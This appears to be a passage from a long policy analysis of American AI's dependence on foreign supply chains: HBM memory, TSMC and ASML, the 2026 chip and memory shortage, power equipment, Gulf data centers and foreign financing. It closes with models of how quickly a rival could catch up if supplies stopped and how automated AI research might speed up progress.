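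Companies partly solve this problem by serving many users at once. The chip reads the parameters once and uses them for, say, 300 conversations, so that reading and calculating take about the same time. With ordinary server memory, which might deliver 0.5 trillion bytes a second, the same read would take 140 milliseconds, and it would take about 2,000 conversations to keep the chip busy. Each conversation needs its own memory, so 2,000 might not fit. Every user would also wait almost seven times as long for each word.

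An AI chip without HBM would therefore still work, but it would leave most of its computing power unused on many tasks. Cerebras and Groq, two American chip companies, avoid HBM by putting a faster kind of memory on the processor itself, but this memory takes up so much space that a large model needs many processors. Their approach reduces dependence on South Korea but requires more wafers from foundries such as TSMC. Nvidia has also designed a chip that uses graphics memory for the first step of answering a question, when the chip processes the user's text and bandwidth matters less, but graphics memory comes from the same three companies as HBM.

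### How to stack memory

HBM starts out as ordinary dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory in phones and computers. The manufacturer etches thousands of tiny vertical holes through each memory die and fills them with copper, which connects the dies once they are stacked. It then grinds the dies thinner than a sheet of paper and stacks 8, 12 or 16 of them on a base die that manages the flow of data.

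Stacking memory chips saves space, but HBM gets its speed from the large number of data lines in each stack. A standard computer memory module has 64 data lines. A stack of HBM3E, used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has 1,024, and a stack of HBM4, used in Blackwell's successor, Rubin, has 2,048. A circuit board has no room for that many wires, so HBM depends on CoWoS packaging.

Manufacturers bond the dies in two main ways. SK Hynix stacks them, melts the solder between all of them at once, and then fills the gaps with a liquid that hardens. Samsung and Micron have mostly put a thin film between the dies and pressed each one into place with heat. SK Hynix's method carries heat away well, which helps explain why the company took an early lead.

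One bad layer can ruin a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If each layer succeeds 99 percent of the time, 89 percent of 12-layer stacks work (0.99¹²). At 97 percent per layer, 69 percent of 12-layer stacks and 61 percent of 16-layer stacks work. A company can therefore be good at making DRAM and still struggle with HBM, as Samsung did for much of 2024 and 2025, when its HBM3E was slow to pass Nvidia's tests.

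HBM4 adds another link to Taiwan. Its base die performs more complex functions than in earlier generations, and SK Hynix has TSMC make it. A crisis in the Taiwan Strait could therefore interrupt the supply of South Korean memory too.

### Micron and production in the United States

SK Hynix had more than half of the HBM market in 2025, with Samsung and Micron competing for second place. Micron's share is roughly 15 percent. These shares can change quickly because Nvidia buys so much of the world's HBM and can divide its orders differently with each new generation.

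Micron is based in Idaho, but it makes its HBM mainly in Taiwan and Japan. In 2025, the United States produced essentially no HBM, and its only large DRAM plant, Micron's fab in Virginia, made older products. If China blockaded Taiwan, Micron could lose more of its production than the South Korean suppliers would.

Micron is trying to change this. In June 2025, it announced plans to invest about $200 billion in the United States, including $50 billion for research. It wants to make 40 percent of its DRAM there and also stack HBM there. The first new fab, in Boise, Idaho, should produce its first wafers in 2027, and Micron plans a second next to it. In January 2026, Micron broke ground on a much larger site near Syracuse, New York, which it does not expect to supply customers until about 2030.

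SK Hynix plans to open a $3.9 billion plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, in 2028. It will stack and package HBM, but the memory dies will still come from South Korea. In Arizona, by contrast, the fab came first and the packaging is still missing. Samsung's new fab in Texas makes processors, and the company has kept its DRAM production in South Korea.

If these plans stay on schedule, the United States will make its first significant amounts of HBM around 2028. Even then, Micron will have only about a sixth of the market unless it gains share from the South Korean companies, and part of its production will stay in Asia. An optimistic guess is that by the end of the decade American plants could supply a tenth to a fifth of the HBM that American chip designers need, about the same as Arizona's current share of TSMC's advanced wafer production.

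### The shortage of 2026

For several years, AI chip designers got more memory by outbidding other industries. DRAM was already a huge market, and AI used little of it. By 2026, AI accounted for most DRAM demand, so chip designers could bid much less supply away from makers of phones and laptops.

In a May 2026 account of the memory shortage, CNAS reported that some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 percent in 2025. The price of flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, rose by more than 300 percent. Analysts expected the shortage to shrink the personal computer market by 11 percent and the smartphone market by 13 percent in 2026. Even Meta, one of the world's richest companies, said it would keep older data centers running longer because it could not get enough new servers.

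HBM makes the shortage worse because it needs three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. If a company moves ten wafers from DRAM to HBM, it gets only as much memory as about three DRAM wafers would have provided. Memory makers can no longer rely on fitting much more data on each wafer, because progress in memory density has stalled over the past decade.

Processors were also in short supply. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive said demand for its advanced chips was about three times what it could supply. Its 3 nm fabs were running at or above their planned capacity, partly because TSMC was delaying maintenance. By spring 2026, customers had booked all of its 2 nm capacity through 2028 and all the capacity of its fourth Arizona fab, which it had not yet begun to build.

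Suppliers' underinvestment a few years earlier, rather than American companies' budgets, limited how many AI chips anyone could buy in 2026. TSMC and the large memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had come out in late 2022 and the AI boom was under way. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure.

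The suppliers had good reason to be cautious. In the 1990s, more than 20 significant companies made memory. They repeatedly built too many factories when prices were high and lost money when prices fell, until only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were left. Those three lost money again in 2023. After the pandemic, TSMC's customers tried to make sure they got enough chips by ordering more than they needed, then later canceled orders. TSMC's chief executive said in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI was real.

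The suppliers expect the shortage to last. SK Hynix's chief executive said it could continue until 2030, while TSMC expected supply to meet demand in 2027 at the earliest. Sellers have some interest in making their products sound scarce, but ASML's order book supports these forecasts, since companies would not be asking about lithography machines for 2030 if they expected a glut soon. The shortage could still end much sooner than suppliers expect, as it has in every memory boom so far, if AI spending falls sharply.

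### Who sets the terms

The shortage shows that rich buyers can't always get what they want when there are few suppliers. According to CNAS, TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Google could not reach its 2026 production target for AI chips because it had not reserved enough capacity in time. TSMC also kept some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even though AI companies would have paid more.

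The suppliers therefore decide how much to build and who gets it, and they consider more than price. Memory makers and TSMC sell much of their output through long-term contracts, so a buyer that comes late may be unable to get more capacity at any price. The best response is to commit early. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for a supply that could reach 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, a large part of the world's production. But letters of intent don't bind anyone to buy, and a cautious memory maker would want a firm contract or money up front before building a fab.

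CNAS argues that the shortage gives the United States "greater leverage". It does give leverage over countries that want to buy AI chips, since American companies design the chips and Washington can decide who gets them. The argument is weaker for the countries that make the chips, because a supplier that decides how many chips Nvidia gets is in a stronger position when Nvidia can sell all of them.

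HBM makers do have one weakness, which is their small number of potential customers. CNAS points out that only a handful of firms in the world need HBM that isn't already built into a chip. Most of these firms are American, and export controls keep the makers from selling such HBM to China. In a normal year, losing Nvidia as a customer would seriously hurt SK Hynix. But in 2026 it could have switched some of its wafers back to ordinary DRAM and sold that memory at record prices. The shortage has therefore strengthened SK Hynix's position by making it less dependent on customers who now need it more.

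The shortage shows that American companies and the American government could do little in the short term if a supplier decided to sell them less. But none of this shows that South Korea or Taiwan would use scarcity for political ends. TSMC turned Nvidia down because it had no free capacity, and it would probably have turned down a Taiwanese customer too.

### Lithography and memory compared

| | EUV machines | High-bandwidth memory |
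|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | ASML | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| American contribution | Light sources from San Diego, other parts from Connecticut | Micron's technology, but almost no production yet |
| How long a purchase lasts | Probably decades, with servicing | As long as the chip it belongs to |
| First effect of a cutoff | Fabs stop expanding | Production of new AI chips falls |
| Most realistic American substitute | New light sources for ASML's machines | Micron fabs in Idaho and New York |

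ASML is much harder to replace than any memory maker. Samsung and Micron already know how to make HBM and could gradually take over SK Hynix's customers if it disappeared. Without ASML, nobody could supply EUV machines, perhaps for a decade or more.

A frontier-first strategist should nevertheless worry more about memory than about lithography. If ASML stopped shipping new machines in December 2026 but continued to service the old ones, TSMC could still make as many wafers in 2027 as it does now, and perhaps more, since it would still be installing machines that ASML had already delivered. If SK Hynix and Samsung stopped selling HBM instead, only Micron's share, about 15 percent of the usual supply, would remain, and AI companies would get few new chips once their stocks of memory ran out. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, the loss of new lithography machines might make little difference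 to who develops it, but a memory cutoff that affected only American companies could decide the race.

The order changes over a longer period. By the mid-2030s, the United States could have enough Micron fabs to get through a break with South Korea, even if it had fewer chips than it wanted. It is much less likely to be making its own EUV machines by then, and many of the machines in its fabs today will need parts that only ASML and its suppliers make.

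Memory is also the better place for a government to start reducing its dependence on other countries. Micron already makes HBM that Nvidia buys, so Washington mainly has to help it build more of its factories in the United States. A guarantee to buy some of their output if the market collapsed would address memory makers' main fear, and it would cost little unless that happened. In lithography, the government can't buy an alternative to ASML, but it can fund startups such as xLight and encourage chipmakers to keep more spare parts in the United States.

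The two dependencies are also connected, because memory makers print the finest layers of their newest DRAM with EUV machines. They have been ordering many more of these machines, and memory accounted for half of ASML's sales of new and used machines in the first half of 2026, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Micron's American fabs will therefore have to compete with SK Hynix, Samsung and TSMC for ASML's machines.

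## Electricity, power equipment and capital from abroad

To use AI chips, American companies also need data centers, electricity and capital. They buy some of their power equipment, raise some of their money and build some of their data centers abroad. But the United States depends much less on any of this than on foreign chips. It has its own fuel, land and rich companies, so losing foreign sites or investors would mainly cause delays and raise costs. Large electrical transformers would be the hardest thing to replace.

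### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to compare the same hypothetical 100-megawatt (MW) AI data center in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. A facility this size is large, but companies now train frontier models on much larger ones.

For each country, they estimated costs and revenue over twelve years. The costs include chips, construction, power, staff and taxes. They assumed that a Blackwell chip initially rents for $10 an hour and that customers use it 70 percent of the time. On these assumptions, a full data center earns nearly $200 million a month, which implies about 39,000 chips. They also assumed that the chips are replaced every four years, added the value of the business at the end of the twelve years, and discounted future money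 by about 6 percent a year. They valued the American data center at roughly $10 billion.

| Change to the American data center | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with 60 percent of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| On-site turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |

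Electricity prices matter less than a delay because chips are so expensive. Under the model's baseline assumptions, an American data center spends less than 5 percent of its revenue on electricity.

The cost of a delay comes mostly from discounting. At 6 percent a year, money that arrives a year late loses 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7 percent, of its value, which is close to the 5.5 percent in the model. A delay would cost more for a company with a higher discount rate. It would also cost more for an AI lab in a close race, because the model values computing power at its rental price and leaves out what the lab would lose if a rival released a better system in the meantime.

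The UAE ranks first, and the United States is second, about 3.5 percent behind. A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, which ranks last. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Finland, Canada and India are all currently within 5.5 percent of the United States, so a company that couldn't get power in Texas could build in one of them at little loss. Companies that could get power there would lose little without these alternatives.

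The order of the top countries is uncertain. In Epoch AI's data, American projects averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, partly out of caution, and averaged them to get 24. Without the increase, the average would be 19 months, which is shorter than the UAE's. They are less confident in their estimates for other countries, and based the one for India's grid mainly on two projects. They also assumed that a data center earns the same revenue everywhere, although they found that cloud prices were 23 percent higher in South Korea. They call their conclusions tentative and are more confident in the general importance of speed than in any single number.

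### Fuel at home, equipment from abroad

The United States produces more natural gas than any other country, and it has plenty of coal, sun and wind. Its reactors run mostly on imported uranium, but no foreign government could shut down American data centers by withholding fuel. Turning fuel into electricity and delivering it is harder than obtaining it, and some of the equipment for that comes from abroad.

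Transformers change the voltage of electricity. Power plants need them because a transmission line loses

P_loss = (P / V)² · R

where P is the power sent, V is the voltage and R is the resistance of the line. Ten times the voltage means a hundredth of the loss. In a simplified line with a resistance of 5 ohms, sending 100 MW at 34,500 volts would waste 42 MW as heat. At 345,000 volts it would waste 0.4 MW. A transformer at the power plant therefore raises the voltage, and others near the data center lower it again.

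North American buyers now wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, and sometimes five, up from about one year before the pandemic. Manufacturers build each one to order, skilled workers are scarce, and many important parts come from China. The main foreign suppliers include Siemens Energy of Germany, HD Hyundai Electric and Hyosung of South Korea, and Hitachi Energy, a Swiss-based subsidiary of Japan's Hitachi. Many transformers also come from factories in Mexico.

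Several of these companies are expanding in the United States. HD Hyundai Electric already has a factory in Alabama, and Hyosung has one in Tennessee. Siemens Energy plans to start making large transformers in North Carolina in 2027, and Hitachi Energy is planning a big plant in Virginia. Dependence on imported transformers is much easier to reduce than dependence on ASML, because the technology is more than a century old and companies in several countries have mastered it. If South Korea stopped exporting transformers, American buyers could order from Germany or Mexico, although they would have to wait longer.

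Gas turbines are also scarce, but the United States makes its own. Three companies dominate the market for large ones: GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. Buyers wait two to three years or more, and GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. The US government could order GE Vernova to serve American data centers first, as it could order a fab in Arizona to make AI chips first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that such orders can easily go wrong in a fast-moving industry, and would rather governments encouraged more production.

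AI companies can also outbid other customers for transformers. A large transformer costs several million dollars, while the data center in the Carnegie model earns nearly $200 million a month, so its owner could pay several times the normal price to open one month sooner and still come out ahead. Outbidding other customers no longer works well for memory, because AI accounts for most of the demand, but utilities and factories around the world still compete for transformers.

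Much of the delay has domestic causes. In 2023, new American power sources took five years on average to get a grid connection. Texas connects them in two to three years by letting power plants connect before the grid operator has finished upgrading the lines, on condition that they reduce output when the lines are full. Speculative requests also lengthen the queues. When utilities ask data center developers to pay for their place, developers withdraw about two thirds of the requests, according to people in the industry.

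Data centers can also make better use of the existing grid. Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so they have spare capacity most of the time. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could connect some 110 gigawatts (GW) of data centers if those centers cut their use of grid power 1 percent of the time. AI data centers will probably use about that much power worldwide in 2030.

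Companies that don't want to wait for the grid can generate power on site, which saves a year or more. Developers of about 30 percent of planned American data centers expect to do this, mostly with gas. Small turbines and engines are easier to get than large ones, although their supply is tightening too. Solar panels with batteries are also quick to install, but China makes most of the world's panels and batteries, so a company that chooses them over a German turbine to save time could become more dependent on China.

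If a shortage of equipment did hold back American data centers, the damage would be moderate. If 25 percent of a year's new chips sat idle for lack of power, American companies would end the year roughly two months behind schedule, a slightly shorter delay than if they had given up 30 percent of the chips to foreign buyers. The delay would be shorter if companies could send some of the idle chips to sites abroad, such as in Canada or Finland.

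### Building in the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia offer both speed and money. Their governments can tell state-owned utilities to prioritize AI, and they face little organized opposition. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced partnerships with both. According to *Global Compute and National Security*, a CNAS report (Egan 2025), the Emirati agreement included a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi deal involved more than $80 billion of cross-border AI investment.

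These numbers are large for the Gulf but small for the world. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, uses a little over 200 MW for about 100,000 Blackwell chips. At that rate, a year's Emirati quota of 500,000 chips would need about 1 GW, and filling the campus would take five years of imports. If all the chips were Blackwells, a year's imports would have as much computing power as about 1.1 million H100s. That is about 2 percent of the roughly 56 million H100 equivalents the world is on track to add in 2027, though the share would be somewhat higher with newer chips.

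In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. The Iranian military also publicly threatened Stargate UAE, OpenAI's project on the Abu Dhabi campus. Fighting disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which handle imported construction materials, and some developers changed their rules for on-site work.

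Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested two versions of the war in their model. In the milder version, construction takes six months longer, costs other than chips and servers rise 10 percent, and war insurance costs 0.5 percent of the investment each year. This puts the UAE about 1.7 percent behind the United States. In the worse version, the delay is a year, those costs rise 20 percent, and insurance costs 1 percent. The UAE drops to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind.

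Even the worse scenario may underestimate the price of insurance. By one estimate, the price of covering $100 million of property in the Gulf rose nineteenfold to $5 million after the war began. If that was an annual price, it was 5 percent of the insured value a year, five times the rate in the worse scenario. Insurers also reduced how much they would cover. Prices may have fallen since, but a company that expects to use a building for decades has to allow for another war.

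Most of the Gulf's announced capacity was still at the planning stage when Phillips-Robins and colleagues published their study in June 2026, and their timelines for the UAE predated the war. The first phase of Stargate UAE, due in 2026, was 200 MW, or 4 percent of the planned campus, so it would be hard to argue that America's lead depends on it.

The Gulf countries generate too little electricity to host much of the world's AI. Together they generated about 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States, and AI data centers will probably use hundreds of terawatt-hours a year by 2030. Gulf governments also have close ties to China, which raises the risk that Chinese companies will use AI chips located there or learn from what runs on them. The United States subsidized chip factories in Arizona to rely less on Taiwan, and moving a large part of its computing power to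 the Persian Gulf would make it dependent on another exposed location.

### Gas and helium for Asian chipmakers

The war in the Gulf also threatened the chip supply chain. Before the war, Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium, a by-product of its natural gas industry, and shipped it through the Strait of Hormuz. Fabs use helium to cool wafers during etching, and for some steps they have no good substitute. South Korea bought most of its helium from Qatar. Taiwan, which generates almost half of its electricity from gas, bought about a third of its liquefied natural gas from Qatar.

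The war doesn't appear to have cut chip production much, though the evidence is indirect. TSMC's chairman blamed the chip shortage in December 2026 on equipment suppliers, not on a lack of gas or helium. South Korea was ASML's largest market in the first half of the year, so South Korean memory makers were still expanding. Higher energy prices must still have raised chipmakers' costs. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that drawing on oil reserves helped soften the disruption to energy supplies, but that this effect could fade.

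The United States is better placed than its suppliers because it is the world's largest exporter of liquefied natural gas and one of the largest producers of helium. It can help keep fabs in Taiwan and South Korea running, which benefits the US AI industry that relies on them and gives both countries a reason to stay on good terms with the United States.

### How much of the money is foreign

The share of AI investment that American technology companies pay for with their own cash has fallen from about 100 percent to 60 percent in three years, according to Bahure in *The economics of the AI boom*. Bahure puts this year's investment at $646 billion, or about $786 billion including data centers that other companies own and finance for the technology companies. For example, Meta leases its $27 billion Louisiana campus from its joint venture with Blue Owl, an American asset manager.

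Most of the outside money is probably American too. Banks, insurers, pension funds and private lenders in the United States supply a great deal of it. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, projected that private lenders' role would grow rapidly. Nobody publishes a single figure for the foreign share, so it has to be estimated from several partial figures.

The role of foreign capital is clearest in the bond market. *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe* (Dina, 2026) reports that five big American technology companies had doubled their debt to $350 billion by July 2026 and were turning to Europe to borrow more. By the end of August, American technology companies had issued about €40 billion of bonds in the European market, according to *Le Big tech affollano i mercati Ue* (Il Sole 24 Ore, 2026), which draws on the ECB's blog. Apollo's *Europe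 Is Financing the US AI Buildout* reports a similar figure, $48 billion, already more than three times the total for 2025.

In early November, Alphabet added €6 billion and Meta set out to raise €8.25 billion, bringing the total in European-currency bonds to at least €54 billion, or about $60 billion. AI-related debt issued in 2026 had reached $599 billion on one estimate and more than $680 billion on a Federal Reserve measure, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). European-currency bonds are therefore about a tenth of that debt. The foreign share could well be higher, since Europeans and Asians also buy bonds in dollars.

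Foreigners buy far more American shares than technology bonds. Private foreign investors bought more than $650 billion of American shares in 2025, over twice as much as the year before, according to The Star's *Squaring ‘Sell America’ with record foreign inflows* (2026). But this total covers every industry, and Microsoft gets no new money when a Norwegian fund buys its shares from an American one. Foreign demand helps companies indirectly by keeping share prices high, which makes it cheaper to issue new shares.

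Foreign investors matter more to the AI labs, which spend more than they earn. The Japanese investor SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI in 2025. SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, are among the original backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. In February 2026, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC co-led a $30 billion round for Anthropic. That month SoftBank promised OpenAI another $30 billion, but Amazon and Nvidia together promised $80 billion. If every foreign investor had refused, OpenAI could probably have raised most of what it wanted in the United States, on worse terms.

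Governments have made much larger promises. Japan pledged to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea $350 billion, in return for lower tariffs. With the $250 billion from Taiwanese companies, the total is $1.15 trillion. That is more than four times all foreign direct investment in the United States in 2025, which was $259 billion according to the Global Business Alliance's *Foreign Direct Investment in the United States, Preliminary 1st Quarter 2026*. The comparison is rough because much of the Japanese pledge consists of loans and guarantees, which don't count as direct investment.

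Some of the promised money may never arrive. Continuum Economics' *U.S. Inflows* found little sign of a surge by the third quarter of 2025 and suggests that some companies announced plans to placate the Trump administration and buy time. Only part of the money is for AI. South Korea set aside $150 billion for shipbuilding. The White House listed up to $332 billion of the Japanese money for energy projects, which could help data centers if the power plants get built.

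A lack of money has not delayed the largest projects so far. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's data center deals and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing power. Lenders accept a lab's promise to pay for many years if a financially stronger company, such as Google or Broadcom, takes on part of the risk. Google and Broadcom do this because they profit when Anthropic uses their chips. Both are American, so this arrangement doesn't need a foreign partner.

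### Why the boom adds so little to American GDP

Trade figures show a much heavier dependence on other countries than financial figures do. Data centers and the equipment in them now cost about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of American GDP, but in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy and looked only at spending above the 2015–2022 trend.

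That extra spending reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumes that 75 percent of it goes on imports, with import shares of nearly 90 percent for computers, about 80 percent for communication equipment and only 10 percent for construction. GDP counts what a country produces, so statisticians add an imported server as investment and subtract it as an import. Subtracting imports worth about 1 percent of GDP leaves a contribution of 0.3 percent. The stock market boom adds about as much again, because people who feel richer spend more.

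Furman cautions that this is only one model, and trade data suggest that the import share could be even higher. His estimate also leaves out any productivity gain from using AI, so it is a poor measure of the data centers' value. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), by contrast, argues that official statistics may understate how much the boom matters. Both can be right, because the United States gets most of the new computing power, while factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico do most of the work that would count toward U.S. GDP if it were done domestically.

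American tariff policy already reflects the country's dependence on foreign hardware. President Trump raised tariffs on most imports in 2025 but exempted AI hardware in the middle of the year, and the Cato Institute found that this hardware entered the country almost tariff-free. Heavy tariffs on servers would have conflicted with the administration's push for companies to build data centers as fast as possible.

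AI imports can also affect how much foreign capital the country as a whole needs. A country that imports more than it exports must cover the difference by borrowing from foreigners or selling them assets. A much larger American trade deficit would therefore require more foreign capital, even if Microsoft paid for every server with its own cash. But Furman finds that the overall trade balance has hardly changed, because the rest of the deficit shrank as AI imports surged. On balance, the buildout has not yet made the United States borrow more from abroad.

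This may not last. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection of $10.3 trillion for the whole buildout from 2025 to 2032, an average of about $1.3 trillion a year. If three quarters of that went on imports, they would cost nearly $1 trillion a year. Americans would have to cut other imports much further, export more, or raise much more money from abroad.

### After the fall in AI shares

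In the autumn of 2026 investors began to doubt that all this spending would pay off. The technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index lost 5 percent in October and fell further in November. Lenders also became more demanding. *美科技巨头密集涌向欧洲发债* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reports that Meta had to offer 7.36 percent on 30-year dollar bonds in early November, 2.2 percentage points more than the US government paid. The next day Meta sold bonds in euros for the first time.

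Companies borrow in Europe because interest rates are lower there, and those with European customers can repay euro debts out of euro income. Borrowing in more markets also keeps them from overloading any one market. Goldman Sachs predicted in *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role in Data Center* (2026) that the largest data center companies would need money from many markets and currencies as they approached the limits of what ordinary bond investors would buy. Goldman earns fees from arranging such deals, but Meta's bond sale fits the prediction.

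Even so, borrowing $100 billion at 2.2 percentage points above the government's rate would cost Meta an extra $2.2 billion a year, less than 2 percent of the $135 billion to $145 billion it planned to invest in 2026. A company that believes it is in a race for transformative AI would not stop over an extra cost that small.

When a company's share price falls, it has to issue more shares to raise the same amount. Meta also planned to raise up to $60 billion by selling shares, and a 20 percent fall in their price would force it to issue 25 percent more of them. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon would still have cash from their existing businesses. OpenAI and other labs that rely on outside investors would find it harder to raise money, and a foreign fund could ask them for more in return, such as a data center in its own country. The UAE has already linked its investments in the United States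 to the American data centers it hosts.

Foreign investors would not necessarily step in if American ones pulled back. SoftBank pays for much of its AI investment by borrowing against shares it owns, so it has less to spend when technology shares fall. Lagarde (2026), the president of the ECB, told members of the European Parliament that investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly, but that heavy borrowing had raised the companies' costs in euros as well as in dollars. The ECB also warns that AI financing is opaque and that disappointing news about AI could spread losses across markets and countries. European lenders would probably become cautious at about the same time as American ones.

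In a slump, the companies would also need less money because they would build less. Furman estimates that if the data center boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is well short of a recession. The slump would do more harm to a frontier-first strategy than to the American economy, because the leader would add chips more slowly while China's state-funded chip program continued.

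## How long a leader could do without its suppliers

A break with foreign suppliers could stop almost all new chips from reaching American data centers, whereas a slump would only slow their arrival. The United States could still run most of its installed AI chips for three to five years, and for much of that time it would probably have more computing power than China if China had only its own factories. Replacing the foreign supply chain would take longer. Much therefore depends on whether better software could keep the United States ahead in the meantime and whether AI could speed up the rebuilding.

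### How long AI chips last

AI chips probably last longer than the three years often claimed by people who doubt the AI boom. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces the claim to a social media post quoting an anonymous Google engineer, who had probably given a paid interview to investors. Better evidence comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95 percent of the graphics processors survived three years. After six years, survival there ranged from over 90 percent in the coolest positions to a little over 60 percent in the warmest. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with Nvidia A100 chips, which came out in 2020.

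Newer chips run hotter and may fail sooner. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a failure rate of 9 percent a year from a Meta study. The figure seems to come from a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s, in which faulty processors or their memory caused 220 interruptions. An interruption doesn't always mean a dead chip, so permanent losses are probably lower. But even if 9 percent of its chips died every year, the leader would still have 75 percent of them after three years and 62 percent after five.

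Repairs could be a bigger problem. IBM has reported hardware failures of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, many of which only the vendor could fix, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running through such failures. A leader without foreign spare parts would have to strip broken servers to mend others. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error records from a university supercomputer to project that large systems also need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to absorb failures.

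Many AI chips are retired while they still work. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that a data center with a fixed supply of power can earn several times as much by giving that power to newer, more efficient chips, which makes the old ones worthless. This matters a great deal to investors, but a country under embargo couldn't buy the newer chips, so the H100s it already had would become more valuable.

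Without newer chips, the leader would also fall behind in its capacity to run AI agents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold, because newer hardware also moves data faster. After a year without deliveries, a leader that had expected to keep up with this growth would have only 22 percent of the agent capacity it had planned on, compared with about 38 percent of the raw computing power.

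### How soon a rival would catch up

Suppose the leader has 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, its rival has 14 percent, and the leader's supply stops. If the rival's stock grows by a factor of g each year, the rival catches up after

t = ln(75/14) / ln(g)

years. If it doubles every year, this takes 2.4 years.

| Yearly growth of the rival's stock | Years to catch up if the leader loses no chips | Years to catch up if 9% of the leader's chips fail each year |
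|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 9.2 | 6.1 |
| 1.5-fold | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 2-fold | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The rival's growth rate matters much more than the leader's breakdowns. It would not be unusual for a country that could buy all the chips it wanted to double its stock every year, because the worldwide stock is growing faster than that. Growth was faster still in 2023, when additions rose roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI.

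But China could not double its stock with its own chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it produced 1 to 4 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025 and would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much in 2026, counting Nvidia's Taiwan-made chips as American. If the world has 100 units of computing power and would normally add 150 in the next year, 1 to 4 percent of those 150 units is 1.5 to 6 units. China needs 61 units to close the gap. If it produced a constant 3 units a year, this would take about 20 years. If its output started at 3 units and doubled every year, it would take 4.4 years. It would take 5.4 years if output started at 1.5 units and 3.5 years if it started at 6.

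These totals may understate how far behind China is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, but only by the chips' official ratings, which may overstate their real performance. China's computing power is also less concentrated. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

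All of this assumes that China can't buy from TSMC either. If TSMC sold China the 150 units that the world would normally add in a year, China would close the gap in about five months. It would actually need longer, because nearly all of those chips are American designs, and Chinese companies would have to prepare their own designs for TSMC's factories. Still, the leader could lose its advantage within a year or two.

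### Progress without new chips

A leader with a fixed stock of chips could still improve its software. If AI did most of this work, progress might speed up, a possibility that researchers call a software intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that leads to better AI systems, which then do more and better research on the same chips. Its 22 authors include Davidson, the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

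The existing chips could support a very large number of AI researchers. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one test, AI systems used an average of 500,000 tokens on research tasks with a time limit of up to eight hours. If a researcher's daily work takes that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers once its models match human experts. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

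More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easiest discoveries come first. Chan and colleagues use the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where A is the quality of the software, E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

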